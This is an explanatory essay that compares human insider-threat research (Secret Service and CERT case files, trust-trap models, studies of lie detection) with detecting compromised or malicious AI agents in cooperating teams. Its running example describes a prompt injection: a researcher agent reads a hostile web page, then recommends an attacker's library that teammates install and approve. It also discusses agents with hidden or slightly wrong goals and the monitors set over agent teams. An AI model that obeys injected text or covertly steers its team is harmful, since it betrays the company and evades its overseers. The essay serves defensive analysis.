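# Detecting a Compromised or Malicious Agent Inside a Cooperating Team: Evidence from Human Insiders and from AI Agents

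## What an insider is, in a workplace and in a team of AI agents

An insider is someone who has or had legitimate access to an organisation and misuses that access against it. Locks, passwords and firewalls keep strangers out but do little to stop someone who already has access. Security staff have to distinguish the insider from colleagues who use the same access every day for ordinary work.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a broader definition. Its *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access or inside knowledge, and the threat includes harm that such a person does "wittingly or unwittingly". This covers an employee who opens an infected attachment as well as a saboteur.

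Companies now give the same kind of access to AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that plan their own steps and act through tools such as a web browser or a file editor. Two or more agents form a team when they exchange messages, share files or memory, or hand each other tasks in pursuit of one goal. CISA's own documents differ on whether an agent can be an insider. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written in May 2026 by six cyber agencies from five countries, including CISA, warns that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat, because the agent has legitimate access and appears to function normally. Four months later CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide*, the new material on AI deals only with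 its use to manipulate or deceive. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at SailPoint, argued in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that the insider category now includes AI agents at work inside a company. The practical question is whether anything people have learned from catching human insiders helps to catch an agent.

### A planner, a researcher, a coder and a reviewer

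Suppose four AI agents maintain a company's web shop, and someone asks them to let customers pay in foreign currencies. The planner splits the job into steps. The researcher searches the web for a suitable currency library (a package of ready-made code) and writes a short report. The coder, the only agent allowed to change the shop's code, makes the change. The reviewer then reads the changed code, runs the tests and approves it.

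One of the pages the researcher opens contains text written for AI models, not people. The researcher's model treats the text as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. From then on, the researcher serves the attacker who wrote the page. Its report is still tidy and mostly accurate, but the library it recommends belongs to the attacker. The coder installs the library because finding libraries is the researcher's job. The reviewer approves the code because it is clean and does what the planner asked for.

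Nobody outside the team touched the shop's code, and each agent nominally kept to its role. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of agent teams, uses much the same chain as its running example, in which outside content enters, trusted agents pass it along, and it reaches an agent with the power to act. Each step may look valid by itself, and the violation becomes clear only to someone who traces across the whole run where the text came from and whose authority it gained along the way.

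Yang and colleagues also sort attackers by where they start. An attacker may control content or services outside the team, act through an authorised user's account, control a member, or control shared components such as the coordinator or the memory store. The attacker who wrote the web page starts outside the team and controls a member once the researcher has read the page. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) calls such an attacker a "malicious content provider", who need not be a user of the system.

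### Kinds of insider and kinds of bad agent

Some human insiders join honestly and turn against their employer later. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University investigation of computer sabotage, opens with a system administrator who had built a defence manufacturer's network alone and resented his shrinking role. He moved the software that ran the manufacturing onto a single server and bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. The company fired him for abusing his coworkers. Code he had hidden in the system then deleted the last copy of the software, which cost the company more than $10 million and led to the loss of some 80 jobs.

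Other insiders mean harm from the day they apply because a spy service or a criminal group has planted them, so colleagues have no change in attitude to notice. When an account is stolen, somebody else does the harm under an employee's name. These kinds overlap. In another of Keeney and colleagues' cases, an application developer who had lost his job logged in three weeks later with a former coworker's password and defaced the company's website. An investigation failed to identify him, and a month and a half later he came back and falsified 4,000 pricing records.

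The main division among AI agents is between malicious and compromised ones. A malicious agent works against the team because of its training, its instructions or its owner's purpose. A compromised agent worked properly at first but now serves an attacker, as the researcher agent does.

A malicious agent that an outsider builds and a company connects to its own systems is a fairly close counterpart to the planted employee. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance mentions attackers who publish such agents under names resembling legitimate ones. An agent that is malicious because of its training is a stranger case, since there may be no attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "agentic insider threat" and likens it to an employee who sincerely believes in a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. The survey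 ranks such people as the most dangerous human insiders, which seems at odds with the case of Keeney and colleagues' administrator, who was angry and knew what he was doing. It also concludes that no test before deployment can detect an agent of this type, but this is true only because it defines such an agent as one that behaves correctly under test. The definition doesn't establish how many real agents fit it.

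The compromised researcher looks at first like a stolen account, because an outsider is acting under a trusted name. The resemblance is partial. When a thief uses a password, a different person sits at the keyboard, perhaps at odd hours and with different habits. The researcher is still there, running on the same model, writing in the same style and doing most of its job. It has more in common with an employee whom a fraudster has deceived, CISA's "unwitting" insider. (Agents can suffer the literal theft too. They log in to services and to one another with secret keys, and an attacker who copies a key can impersonate the agent without altering it in the least.)

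The employee who turns against an employer is the hardest kind of insider to match with an AI agent. The survey's nearest equivalent is an agent whose behaviour drifts over a long deployment. But the administrator had a grievance and a history with the people he harmed, whereas the researcher changed sides in the time it takes to read a page.

### How an agent team works

Yang and colleagues define a team by how its members interact. The members must be separately addressable, and one member's output must be able to affect another member through messages, shared state, collective decisions or delegated actions. The four agents in the web shop could therefore all run on the same model and still be a team.

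Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how the AI company's coding agent does this. One session acts as the lead. It starts the teammates, names them and gives each a first instruction. A role can be a reusable written description with a list of the tools the teammate may use. Each agent has a mailbox file for messages, and any teammate can write to any other by name. A shared task list serves as common memory, where teammates see which tasks are pending, claim one and mark it complete.

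Each teammate also has its own context window, the text that its model can take into account at one time, and the lead's conversation does not carry over into it. In the web shop, the coder receives the researcher's report but never sees the page it was based on, so the coder has no direct way to notice what happened.

Formal work on insiders in agent teams starts from the same position. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026), malicious agents read their neighbours' messages, send their own and declare decisions like everyone else, and differ only in having a hidden objective. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) considers a single insider that knows the other agents' standing instructions but has no access to their internal states. It can influence them only through what it says and the decisions it declares. The researcher is limited in the same way, since it cannot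 edit the shop's code and does its harm by writing something that the coder believes.

Permissions pass down the team by delegation. In Claude Code, teammates generally start with the lead's permission settings, and if the user has switched off permission prompts for the lead, they are off for every teammate. Anthropic has built in some limits. The software tells the receiving agent that a message came from another agent and not from the user. A teammate cannot consent on the user's behalf, or get around a refusal by asking another teammate. In one operating mode, a classifier, a program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable, reviews every message before delivery. Most of these rules guard against agents claiming authority they don't have. An agent can make a bad recommendation about a currency library without claiming any authority, so only the classifier has much chance of stopping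 it.

Excess permissions make a takeover worse. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and whose output other agents trust. An attacker who compromises a minor tool used by the agent can change contracts and approve payments through it. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted party that misuses its powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. The logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays detection.

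Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most work, but teams can be far larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, sharing notes through a database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, without internet access, so no web page could have reached it. The web shop cannot cut off internet access for its whole team without giving up its researcher.

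### Measuring a detector

Mika Aalto, head of the security company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles", because the people under watch are authorised users doing their jobs. Four numbers make the difficulty exact. The hit rate is the share of hostile cases that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that really are hostile, whatever the detector does. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, and it follows from the other three:

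precision = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the true alarms and the denominator is all alarms, both as shares of all cases.

Suppose the company's agents complete 10,000 jobs a month, and in 10 of them an attacker has taken over one agent, which is a base rate of 0.1%. A detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 9 of the 10 bad jobs, but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision is 9 out of 109, or roughly 8%. About eleven in twelve alarms are false because the 1% is a share of the harmless jobs, not of the alarms.

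On a test set in which half the jobs are hostile, the same detector's precision rises to 99%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate, and the base rate needs a unit. With four agents to a job, the company's base rate of 0.1% by job becomes 0.025% by agent.

Anomaly detection means learning what normal activity looks like and flagging activity that differs from it. It needs no examples of past attacks, but it flags harmless activity that is unusual and can miss an insider whose misconduct looks like ordinary work.

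Separation of duties is the rule that no single member may carry out every step of a sensitive task. In the web shop, the coder may write a change but not approve it.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises such a rule for agents, with distinct roles called "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". Where the stakes are high, it advises requiring human approval as well as agreement among agents. The web shop already had this kind of division, but the attack still succeeded. The reviewer checked what the coder wrote but not where the recommendation came from.

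### When a finding about people carries over

A finding about people applies to AI agents only if the mechanism that produced it is also present in the agents; similar wording or a similar outcome is not enough.

For example, the advice to watch for resentful employees works, if it does, because resentment drives some sabotage and shows in behaviour beforehand. The researcher's takeover involved no resentment, so the advice is useful there only if a takeover leaves some other trace, which would need separate evidence. The comparison is less clear for trust. People tend to stop checking a colleague who has been reliable. The coder may accept the researcher's report for a comparable reason, or simply because its instructions don't call for a check. These two causes would lead to the same harm but need different remedies.

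AI agents differ from people in ways that call for caution. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that human insider threats depend on motivation and limited attention, whereas agents can persist for long periods under valid credentials and coordinate several tasks at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that agents can work for longer than people and absorb large amounts of information instantly, but are prone to stating invented things as fact. Anthropic acknowledges that very little is known about how agents behave in complex, real-world teams.

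The evidence on human insiders and AI agents is of several kinds, which do not all support the same sort of conclusion. Case files show what known insiders did before the harm. Keeney and colleagues worked backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea, and they warn that their cases may not represent those that never reached the press, the courts or the Secret Service. A file on a saboteur also cannot show how many harmless employees behaved the same way. Models, whether equations or simulations, show what would follow if their assumptions about people were right.

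Experiments can show cause if they include a proper comparison. Yang and colleagues point out that a failure inside an agent team does not prove that the agents' interaction caused it, so they ask for a matching run without the interaction. Detector benchmarks measure hit rates and false positive rates on prepared data, at a base rate the designers chose. Audits show whether a control operated in a real organisation and what got past it. Incident reports show that something can happen outside a laboratory, and often how somebody noticed it, but they omit insiders who were never discovered.

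## Case files of caught insiders: which warning signs came first

In January 2002 the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, began a joint study of current and former employees who had misused their organisations' computers. They gathered about 150 American cases from 1996 to 2002, using press and court databases and the Secret Service's own files. Like the Secret Service's earlier studies of people who posed a threat to public officials and schoolchildren, the study looked for behaviour that somebody could have acted on in time.

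Keeney and colleagues studied the 49 cases in which the insider mainly wanted to damage the organisation or a particular person. For each case, they read investigators' reports, court records and news articles, interviewed companies and police where they could, and tried to answer several hundred questions about what the insider had said and done before the damage. They could not answer every question for every case, so each percentage they report is a share of the cases for which they had an answer.

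### What saboteurs did beforehand

An event or series of events triggered the attack in 92% of the cases. The most common trigger was losing the job (47%), followed by a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the cases. By the time of the attack, 59% of the saboteurs no longer worked for the organisation.

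Before the attack, 80% of the insiders had drawn attention for their behaviour, mostly for lateness, unexplained absence, arguments with coworkers or poor work. Someone in the workplace had nearly always noticed, and in 74% of these cases the behaviour had consequences for the insider. Employers saw these people as difficult employees rather than as security threats.

Signs of the attack itself were less common. Although 62% of the saboteurs planned ahead, the planning was noticeable in only 37% of cases, usually on the computer system. In 31% of cases someone else, most often a coworker, knew something about the insider's plans or activities. In 20% the insider made a direct threat, but all except one of these insiders made it to someone other than the target.

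One technician disliked his job installing computers and helping staff use them. He told his employer by email that he would do one task "with very little effort and no attention to detail", and told a coworker that he might end up pummelling the company's owner at lunch. When he resigned, the owner let him keep his email access as a paying customer. Several weeks later, he used fake accounts to change the company's administrative passwords and delete its billing system. He had already written to a relative and a former coworker that he intended to harm the company.

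In that case the evidence was plain to anyone who had all the emails. But across the 49 cases, the more closely a sign was tied to sabotage, the fewer saboteurs showed it. A manager who waited for a threat would have missed four in five saboteurs. Looking for lateness and arguments would have picked out most of them, but also many people who were merely late and argumentative.

Resentment wasn't universal either. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) describes an employee who was not disgruntled at all. He worked for a company that supplied address information for emergency calls, and he deleted the database and stole the backup tapes because he hoped to "save the day" and impress a new supervisor.

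### Who noticed the damage

People outside the security staff, including customers and supervisors, detected 71% of the incidents, usually because they noticed wrong information or a system that had stopped working. Investigators then identified the insider by manual procedures alone in 75% of cases. System logs helped identify the insider in 70% of cases, so the evidence often existed, but people looked for it only after the harm had occurred.

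The small size of many victim organisations may explain part of this. *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Information Technology and Telecommunications Sector* (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008) found that 62% of the organisations attacked in that sector had 500 employees or fewer. The sector accounted for 63% of the sabotage cases, and some of those small companies may have had no security staff to notice anything.

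In 60% of the sabotage cases, the insider used a compromised account, such as a colleague's login or an unauthorised account the insider had created. In 92% of those cases, the account had shown nothing suspicious before the first incident. Monitoring accounts alone would have given almost no warning, at least from the records companies kept at the time.

### The follow-up of 30 cases

*The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) re-examines 30 of the 49 cases to see how they developed over time. A precursor is something that comes before the harm and is associated with it. The paper distinguishes behavioural precursors, which involve personal conduct or dealings with other people, from technical precursors, which involve a computer or electronic media.

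Behavioural precursors had come to the attention of supervisors or coworkers in 97% of the cases. In 87% there were technical precursors that the organisation failed to detect. In 75% the insider had created an access path unknown to the organisation, for example a backdoor account, which is a hidden login known only to the person who made it. (Moore and colleagues also used these cases to model how trust reduces monitoring.)

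The 97% comes from the same set of cases as the earlier 80%, so it is not independent confirmation. Moore and colleagues chose these 30 cases because their files held enough information for the modelling, and a file is likely to be fuller when coworkers had a lot to say about the person. They also state that all 30 insiders had "personal predispositions" that raised the risk, such as a history of breaking rules or serious trouble getting on with people. But Band and colleagues, who worked with 30 sabotage cases from the same study, report that data on predispositions were available for only 60% of them.

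The lists of precursors are also broad. The behavioural list runs from violence and drug use to mood swings, poor hygiene and breaches of the dress code. The technical list includes backdoor accounts and hacking tools, but also failure to document software, which is common among honest programmers. In one of Band and colleagues' cases, a lead developer refused to give new managers any backups or documentation, and a month after learning that he faced demotion, he wiped the only copy of the source code. The missing documentation was a serious sign there because nobody else had the code, a fact that a checklist counting only missing documentation would not record.

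### The critical pathway

Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist who advised US agencies on insider crime, put signs like these in order, drawing on ten cases he had analysed in depth. His critical pathway, as Band and colleagues summarise it, begins with personal predispositions. Stress at work or at home then acts on them, and the person reacts badly, for instance by quarrelling or breaking rules. Management does too little or the wrong thing, and the attack follows.

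The model is useful because it includes management's response to the early signs, but choosing that response is difficult. Punishment can deepen the grievance, while ignoring a broken rule can encourage the person to break a bigger one. Shaw concluded that many managers' interventions had made matters worse.

Band and colleagues describe a database administrator at a US government agency who had earned letters of commendation before doctors diagnosed a depressive disorder. Her performance declined, and her male coworkers began overriding her technical decisions. She complained to human resources, which took no action, and her supervisor later demoted her. She filed a discrimination complaint and took a job elsewhere. When she heard that the complaint had failed, she logged in remotely and deleted critical data, which took 115 employees 1,800 hours to restore.

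Every step of her story fits the pathway. But many people fall ill, quarrel with colleagues and file complaints without deleting anything, and the model doesn't include figures for how many people start on this pathway and then leave it. Band and colleagues call their models descriptive and say that prediction would need more data.

### Fraud, theft and espionage

Saboteurs are only one kind of insider. The joint study's first report, *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), covered 23 incidents. According to Route Fifty's *Secret Service and CERT analyze insider threats* (2004), these insiders fitted no common profile and did not need technical skills.

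Two later reports each covered a whole sector, so they mixed different kinds of crime. Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore's report covered technology companies. *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Government Sector* (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues, 2008) covered 36 incidents, 21 of which were fraud. Comparing these reports with the sabotage report gives a rough idea of how the warning signs vary with the type of crime.

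| Report | Incidents | Involved sabotage | Behaviour had caused concern | Seen as disgruntled | Others knew something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage (Keeney and colleagues) | 49 | 100% | 80% | 57% | 31% |
| Technology companies (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore) | 52 | 58% | 55% | 32% | 46% |
| Government (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues) | 36 | 33% | 43% | 21% | 58% |

Reports with a smaller share of sabotage cases also have a smaller share of insiders whose behaviour had worried anyone. If 80% of the saboteurs in the two mixed reports also drew attention, then only about 20 to 25% of the fraudsters and thieves did. This estimate is crude, since some percentages count people and others count incidents, and the reports share many of their sabotage cases. Still, it suggests that the familiar description of an insider as a troubled employee mostly fits saboteurs. In the government cases,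 84% of the insiders had no recorded violation of the organisation's policies.

The last column shows the opposite pattern, probably because fraud often needs accomplices or customers. In 64% of the technology-company cases where others knew something, some of them took part and benefited. Those participants had good reason to keep quiet, so the higher figure doesn't mean more people were likely to raise an alarm.

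Fraud can leave signs in transaction records. In one government case, an employee and two colleagues spent 18 months reducing or cancelling property and business owners' bills in return for fees. A routine quality check found 32 large alterations with no recorded explanation. An office manager had also seen the employee at a terminal where he had no reason to be, but the check would have found the alterations even if his behavior had raised no suspicion.

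The CERT Insider Threat Center later built on the banking report with a study of 80 fraud cases in financial services. The cases dated from 2005 to 2012, according to Help Net Security's *Insider threat in financial services sector*. On average, the insiders had been in their jobs for more than five years before they began the fraud, and their employers took nearly three more years to detect it, according to PR Newswire's *Study Probes Insider Threat in Financial Services Sector* (2012). Close monitoring limited to an employee's first few years would therefore often have ended before the fraud began.

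For theft of information, timing was more informative than job dissatisfaction. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011) examined 48 cases and found signs of dissatisfaction in 23%. In 27 of the cases, the insider acted mostly alone, often taking work to a new job or their own business. Many of these insiders seemed to feel the work belonged to them. In the other 21, a leader recruited insiders for a larger plan, and dissatisfaction appeared in 10%.

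Overall, 56% of the thieves took material within a month of resigning, so an employer can look for unusually large downloads during that period. This is a narrower search than watching everyone's mood. But most people who resign aren't stealing anything, and 79% of the thieves took material from their own area of work, where their access would have looked normal.

Band and colleagues compared the 30 sabotage cases with nine espionage cases involving computers. The Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department body, picked the nine from its database of more than 150 espionage events, which it had compiled from public sources. Band and colleagues concluded that spies and saboteurs share so many features that the two crimes are variations on the same behaviour. The crimes look alike partly because, to find a match, the researchers sometimes had to describe them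 more abstractly in their common model than in the separate model of each crime.

Spies and saboteurs differ considerably in their details. The spies often needed money, and some kept spying because of their relationship with a foreign handler. They mostly used their own authorised access over a long period, whereas saboteurs typically attacked once, after leaving the organisation. Organisations usually found saboteurs after a system broke, and spies after learning of suspicious activity outside work.

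Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow for more than 15 years, left many technical warning signs. When colleagues found a password-cracking program on his computer, he said he needed it to install a colour printer. When they caught him probing his supervisor's machine, he said he was demonstrating flaws in the FBI's security. They accepted both excuses. He began spying three years after his background investigation, so vetting at the start of his career could not have revealed his spying.

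Michael Peri, an army signals specialist, showed his colleagues far fewer warning signs. He fled to East Germany with a laptop and military secrets the day before he was to give a presentation for a "Soldier of the Month" award. He felt overworked and was terrified of public speaking, but his peers and supervisors did not know how afraid he was.

### The employees who did nothing

All these researchers worked from known cases. In *Insider Threats* (Schneier, 2005), the security specialist Bruce Schneier objected that Keeney and colleagues had looked only at attacks that somebody noticed, and that a disrupted network is far easier to notice than a theft. He also complained that they did not seem to acknowledge the problem, which is a little unfair, since they warned that the cases may not be representative. The bias still probably inflates the figures that people quote, because investigators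 are more likely to identify an angry administrator whose system fails soon after he loses his job than a calm saboteur with no known grievance.

In one of the government cases, a network administrator planted destructive code, then altered the logs so that his supervisor appeared to have done it. The agency put the supervisor on leave, despite his protests. The administrator came under suspicion only when he began behaving oddly and investigators traced items stolen from the office to him. If he had behaved normally and stolen nothing, the case files might have named the wrong person.

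Many other cases never reach the courts. Band and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which 72% of the organisations that had suffered insider attacks said they had handled at least one internally, without taking legal action or involving the police.

The larger gap is the lack of a comparison group. We can't judge how useful such behaviour is as a warning sign without knowing how many other employees had drawn attention for their behaviour.

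If 80% of saboteurs and 20% of all staff show such behaviour, and 1 employee in 2,000 is a saboteur, a company of 10,000 people has 5 saboteurs. The 20% and 1 in 2,000 figures are assumptions. Four of the saboteurs show the signs, but so do about 2,000 other employees, so a flagged employee has about a 0.2% chance of being a saboteur. That is four times the chance for an employee picked at random, but the company would still have to investigate about 500 people for each saboteur it found.

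The answer depends heavily on what share of all staff behaved this way, which the case files don't include. If only 2% did, the chance that someone who behaved this way was a malicious insider would rise to about 2%. If 80% did, the behaviour would be useless as a warning sign.

A rarer sign can produce fewer false alarms. Keeney and colleagues found direct threats in 20% of their cases. If 1 in 1,000 other employees also makes a threat at some point, then in the same company this sign would flag one saboteur and about ten other people, so a flagged employee would have roughly a 9% chance of being a saboteur. But it would miss four of the five saboteurs. A company could reasonably use both signs, responding urgently to threats and handling lateness and quarrels through ordinary good management.

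In 2006, Band and colleagues proposed making the missing comparison by turning the signs into a checklist and applying it to the personnel records of ordinary employees, including people with no history of risk. This would show how often the signs occur without an attack. They also wanted to follow people with risk factors over time, so that cases would not be selected by their outcome.

Research on ordinary workplaces provides part of the comparison. Band and colleagues cite Dupré and Barling, who found that feeling victimised by a supervisor is relatively common and often comes with a wish for revenge, but that fear of the consequences holds most people back. A grievance alone therefore looks like a weak sign. Moore and colleagues, in a 2011 paper on theft, cite Salgado's review of 44 studies relating personality to deviant behaviour, absence, accidents and staff turnover, which found that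 conscientiousness and agreeableness predicted deviance at work. But workplace deviance covers a wide range of misconduct, much of it minor, so we cannot tell from these results how often a given sign points to a saboteur.

Moore and colleagues at CERT warned in 2008 that findings from such case comparisons "cannot be generalized with any degree of confidence" to other cases of the same kind, and the 2011 paper repeats the warning. The technical signs are also dated. Band and colleagues expected the specific indicators from 1996 to 2002 to change with the technology, even if saboteurs kept leaving some trace of their preparations.

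Some case files do show early warnings of sabotage. These warnings came from insiders who developed a grievance over time, let it show at work, and often had to prepare the attack in advance.

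## Trust between colleagues: how it hides an insider and what it is worth

The lead developer who wiped his employer's only copy of its source code had worked for years under managers who never asked him for a backup. According to Band and colleagues, they thought asking would show distrust. Police later found an encrypted copy at his home, but he withheld the passphrase for another four months. In total, the organisation could not change its software for more than half a year.

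### The trust trap

The CERT researchers call this kind of failure the trust trap. Moore and colleagues explain it by separating the actual risk of an attack, which depends on what the insider is doing, from the risk that managers perceive. Managers perceive only what they discover, and how much they discover depends on how hard they look.

The trap starts when managers who trust an employee monitor him less and so find fewer warning signs. They conclude that the risk is low, trust him more, and monitor him even less, although he may be no safer than before. The cycle can continue until the damage is too obvious to miss.

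Managers can neglect checks without being naive. Moore and colleagues describe some who skip them to keep relations friendly and others who let them lapse because something else is more urgent.

In this loop, more trust means less monitoring, and more perceived risk means less trust. These two negative links cancel out, so the loop strengthens any change. A loop with an odd number of negative links corrects itself, as a thermostat does. The trust trap can also run in reverse. A manager who finds one hidden account becomes less trusting, monitors more closely and may find another.

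*Modeling the Emergence of Insider Threat Vulnerabilities* (Martinez-Moyano, Rich and colleagues, 2006) describes two more loops that operate alongside it. One of them, the detection trap, can occur even if managers trust nobody. An organisation with poor security tools notices few warning signs, so its managers see little reason to pay for better ones, and detection gets worse.

In the other loop, unobserved emboldening, the insider tries something small, such as opening a file he has no reason to read, and nobody reacts. He decides that he is unlikely to be caught and tries something bigger. A single missed sign therefore leaves the managers thinking that nothing is happening and the insider thinking that nobody is looking.

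Band and colleagues add that an insider can draw the same lesson when managers notice a broken rule and let it pass, even if they are quietly gathering evidence. Punishing him may not solve the problem, because he may then hide his conduct better.

### How the models work

These loops come from system dynamics, a method of modelling how a problem develops over time. A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, and a flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves it. Feedback occurs when the level of a stock affects the flows that change it.

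Cappelli, Desai and colleagues, in *Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat (MERIT)*, apply this to access paths, which are ways into a critical system, such as accounts and passwords. One stock contains the insider's paths that the organisation knows about, and the other contains those it doesn't. Over any period:

change in unknown paths = paths acquired + paths forgotten − paths discovered

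change in known paths = paths discovered − paths forgotten − paths disabled

An insider can gain an access path unknown to the company by, for example, creating a secret account. The company can also lose track of a path it once knew about, such as when a manager gives a developer the administrator password during a busy period and then leaves without recording it. Auditors can discover unknown paths by checking accounts. The difference between known and unknown paths matters most when a company fires someone, because it can disable only the paths it knows about.

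In one simulation, the company fires the insider in about week 32. With "audit quality" set at 50%, he still has enough paths unknown to the company to attack in about week 38. At 80%, he never attacks. The outcome changes between 68% and 69%, but no company could tell whether its own audits were good enough, because Cappelli and colleagues had yet to work out what an audit of a given quality would involve.

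The researchers compared the model's output with a fictional case, set at a company called iAssemble and based on common features of the real cases. In the story, an employee shares his password with a colleague to speed up a joint project. The company later fires the colleague, who uses the password to get back in and plant destructive code.

Martinez-Moyano and colleagues simulate how a defender judges what he sees. The defender scores each event using a weighted sum of clues and acts only if the score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 4.0 and he gives a score of 3.0 to an event that deserved 4.1, he misses a real warning. While he notices nothing bad, he grows complacent and the organisation becomes less secure. Meanwhile, the insider keeps testing the system and attacks once he is confident enough of success. The defender lowers the threshold only after the attack. The researchers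 held the security technology constant, so changes in people's behaviour produce the whole effect.

The researchers built this model of long-term fraud using data from more than 200 discovered insider cases. They chose settings that made the simulated insider behave like the real ones, so the resemblance does not test the model. They call for experiments on which clues people look at, and for data from real organisations.

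Moore and colleagues also caution that system dynamics cannot predict when an attack will come or what it will cost, though it can suggest whether an organisation would be better off with a measure than without it. A simulation of the trust trap shows that such a loop could wear down an organisation's defences without anyone noticing, but it does not measure how many organisations are caught in one.

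The case files don't establish that trust weakened monitoring either. In most of the sabotage cases, the organisation had missed technical signs, which Band and colleagues blame on inadequate monitoring. The trust trap would lead to inadequate monitoring, but so would an overworked IT department. Band and colleagues also acknowledge that they sometimes lacked data and had to infer the causes of behaviour. To show that trust was responsible, researchers would need to measure trust and monitoring over time, including in organisations where nothing went wrong.

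### Robert Hanssen and the unread logs

The case of Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, fits all three loops fairly well. His colleagues accepted his excuses for a password-cracking program and for probing his supervisor's computer. Band and colleagues report that he faced no consequences either time and that nobody monitored him more closely afterwards. The FBI also knew that he had repeatedly mishandled classified information and had been physically aggressive towards a female employee, but it dealt with neither effectively.

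Hanssen could search the FBI's whole case database, and he looked up his own name and the addresses of the places where he left material for his handlers to see whether anyone suspected him. After an investigation began, he followed its progress, and he grew bolder when he learned that the FBI suspected a CIA employee instead.

The FBI's database logged every search Robert Hanssen made, including the terms he typed, but nobody reviewed the logs until he came under suspicion. The FBI thus had a record of an agent repeatedly searching for information about himself, and nobody would have needed to judge his character to read it. Hanssen also broke into a senior official's files and reported the break-in to his superiors, which hid his intention to sell what he had found.

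Hanssen gave Moscow more than 6,000 pages of classified documents and the identities of three Russians working for the United States, two of whom Russia executed. Trust was one reason he lasted so long. Another was that few agents used the database's stronger protections for sensitive cases, because they were too complicated.

The trust of an organization's leaders can protect an insider even when his immediate colleagues do not trust him. The administrator who destroyed a manufacturer's software had a supervisor who objected to his moving the critical programs onto one server and had tried to fire him. The owners overruled the supervisor, and management declined to monitor the administrator's computer activity. Band and colleagues attribute this to his long service and his personal ties to senior managers. In the weeks before he lost his job, he tested his destructive code on the company's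 system three times after working hours.

### Telling lies from truth

People in general are poor at spotting lies, so Hanssen's colleagues need not have been unusually gullible to miss his. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special aids or training, whether others were lying. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

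At these rates, a manager's judgement would be a very poor way to detect lies. Suppose employees give 1,000 explanations for odd behaviour and 10 are lies, an assumed base rate of 1%. A manager with average judgement would disbelieve about 5 of the lies, along with 386 of the 990 true explanations. Only about 1.2% of the explanations he rejected would be lies, barely above the base rate. He would be right about 609 times in all, whereas a manager who believed everyone would be right 990 times but miss every lie.

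Most of the people judging in the experiments had only a short statement from a stranger and could not check the facts, whereas colleagues in an office know one another and can often look something up. But familiarity could also make colleagues more inclined to believe one another.

In *Truth-Default Theory* (2014), the communication researcher Timothy Levine draws on findings like these to argue that people normally take a statement as honest without even considering that it might be false. They start to doubt when prompted by something such as an obvious motive to lie, a conflict with facts they know or a warning from someone else. Levine considers this habit sensible because most statements are honest and people could hardly cooperate if they questioned them all. But the habit also means that a liar will usually succeed if nothing prompts doubt.

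People seldom discover lies by watching the liar. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered. Most had relied on information from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie was told. The study could not include lies that the students never discovered, but its results still suggest that managers would do better to check records than to watch employees for signs of lying.

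Hanssen's excuse for his password-cracking program was that he needed to install a colour printer. This was partly true, because he used the program to obtain the system administrator's password and then installed the printer, so even a perfect lie detector might have failed to catch him. But his colleagues didn't need to judge his honesty, because cracking the password was a flagrant breach of the rules whatever his reason.

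### Why colleagues keep quiet

Some colleagues notice a problem and say nothing. In a 2003 study for PERSEREC, *Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies found that people were generally willing to report conduct with a clear connection to national security. They were much more reluctant to report a colleague's drinking, debts or emotional problems, because they often saw no connection. Colleagues therefore tend to keep quiet about the kinds of behaviour that are common on lists of early warning signs.

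Fear can also keep people quiet. Band and colleagues describe a network engineer at a manufacturer who installed a webcam in the computer room to watch his staff from home, taunted them by telephone and called himself "King". His coworkers doubted his technical ability, but the company had recently fired several people and they were afraid to complain. They kept quiet because they did not trust their employer to treat them fairly, rather than because they trusted the engineer.

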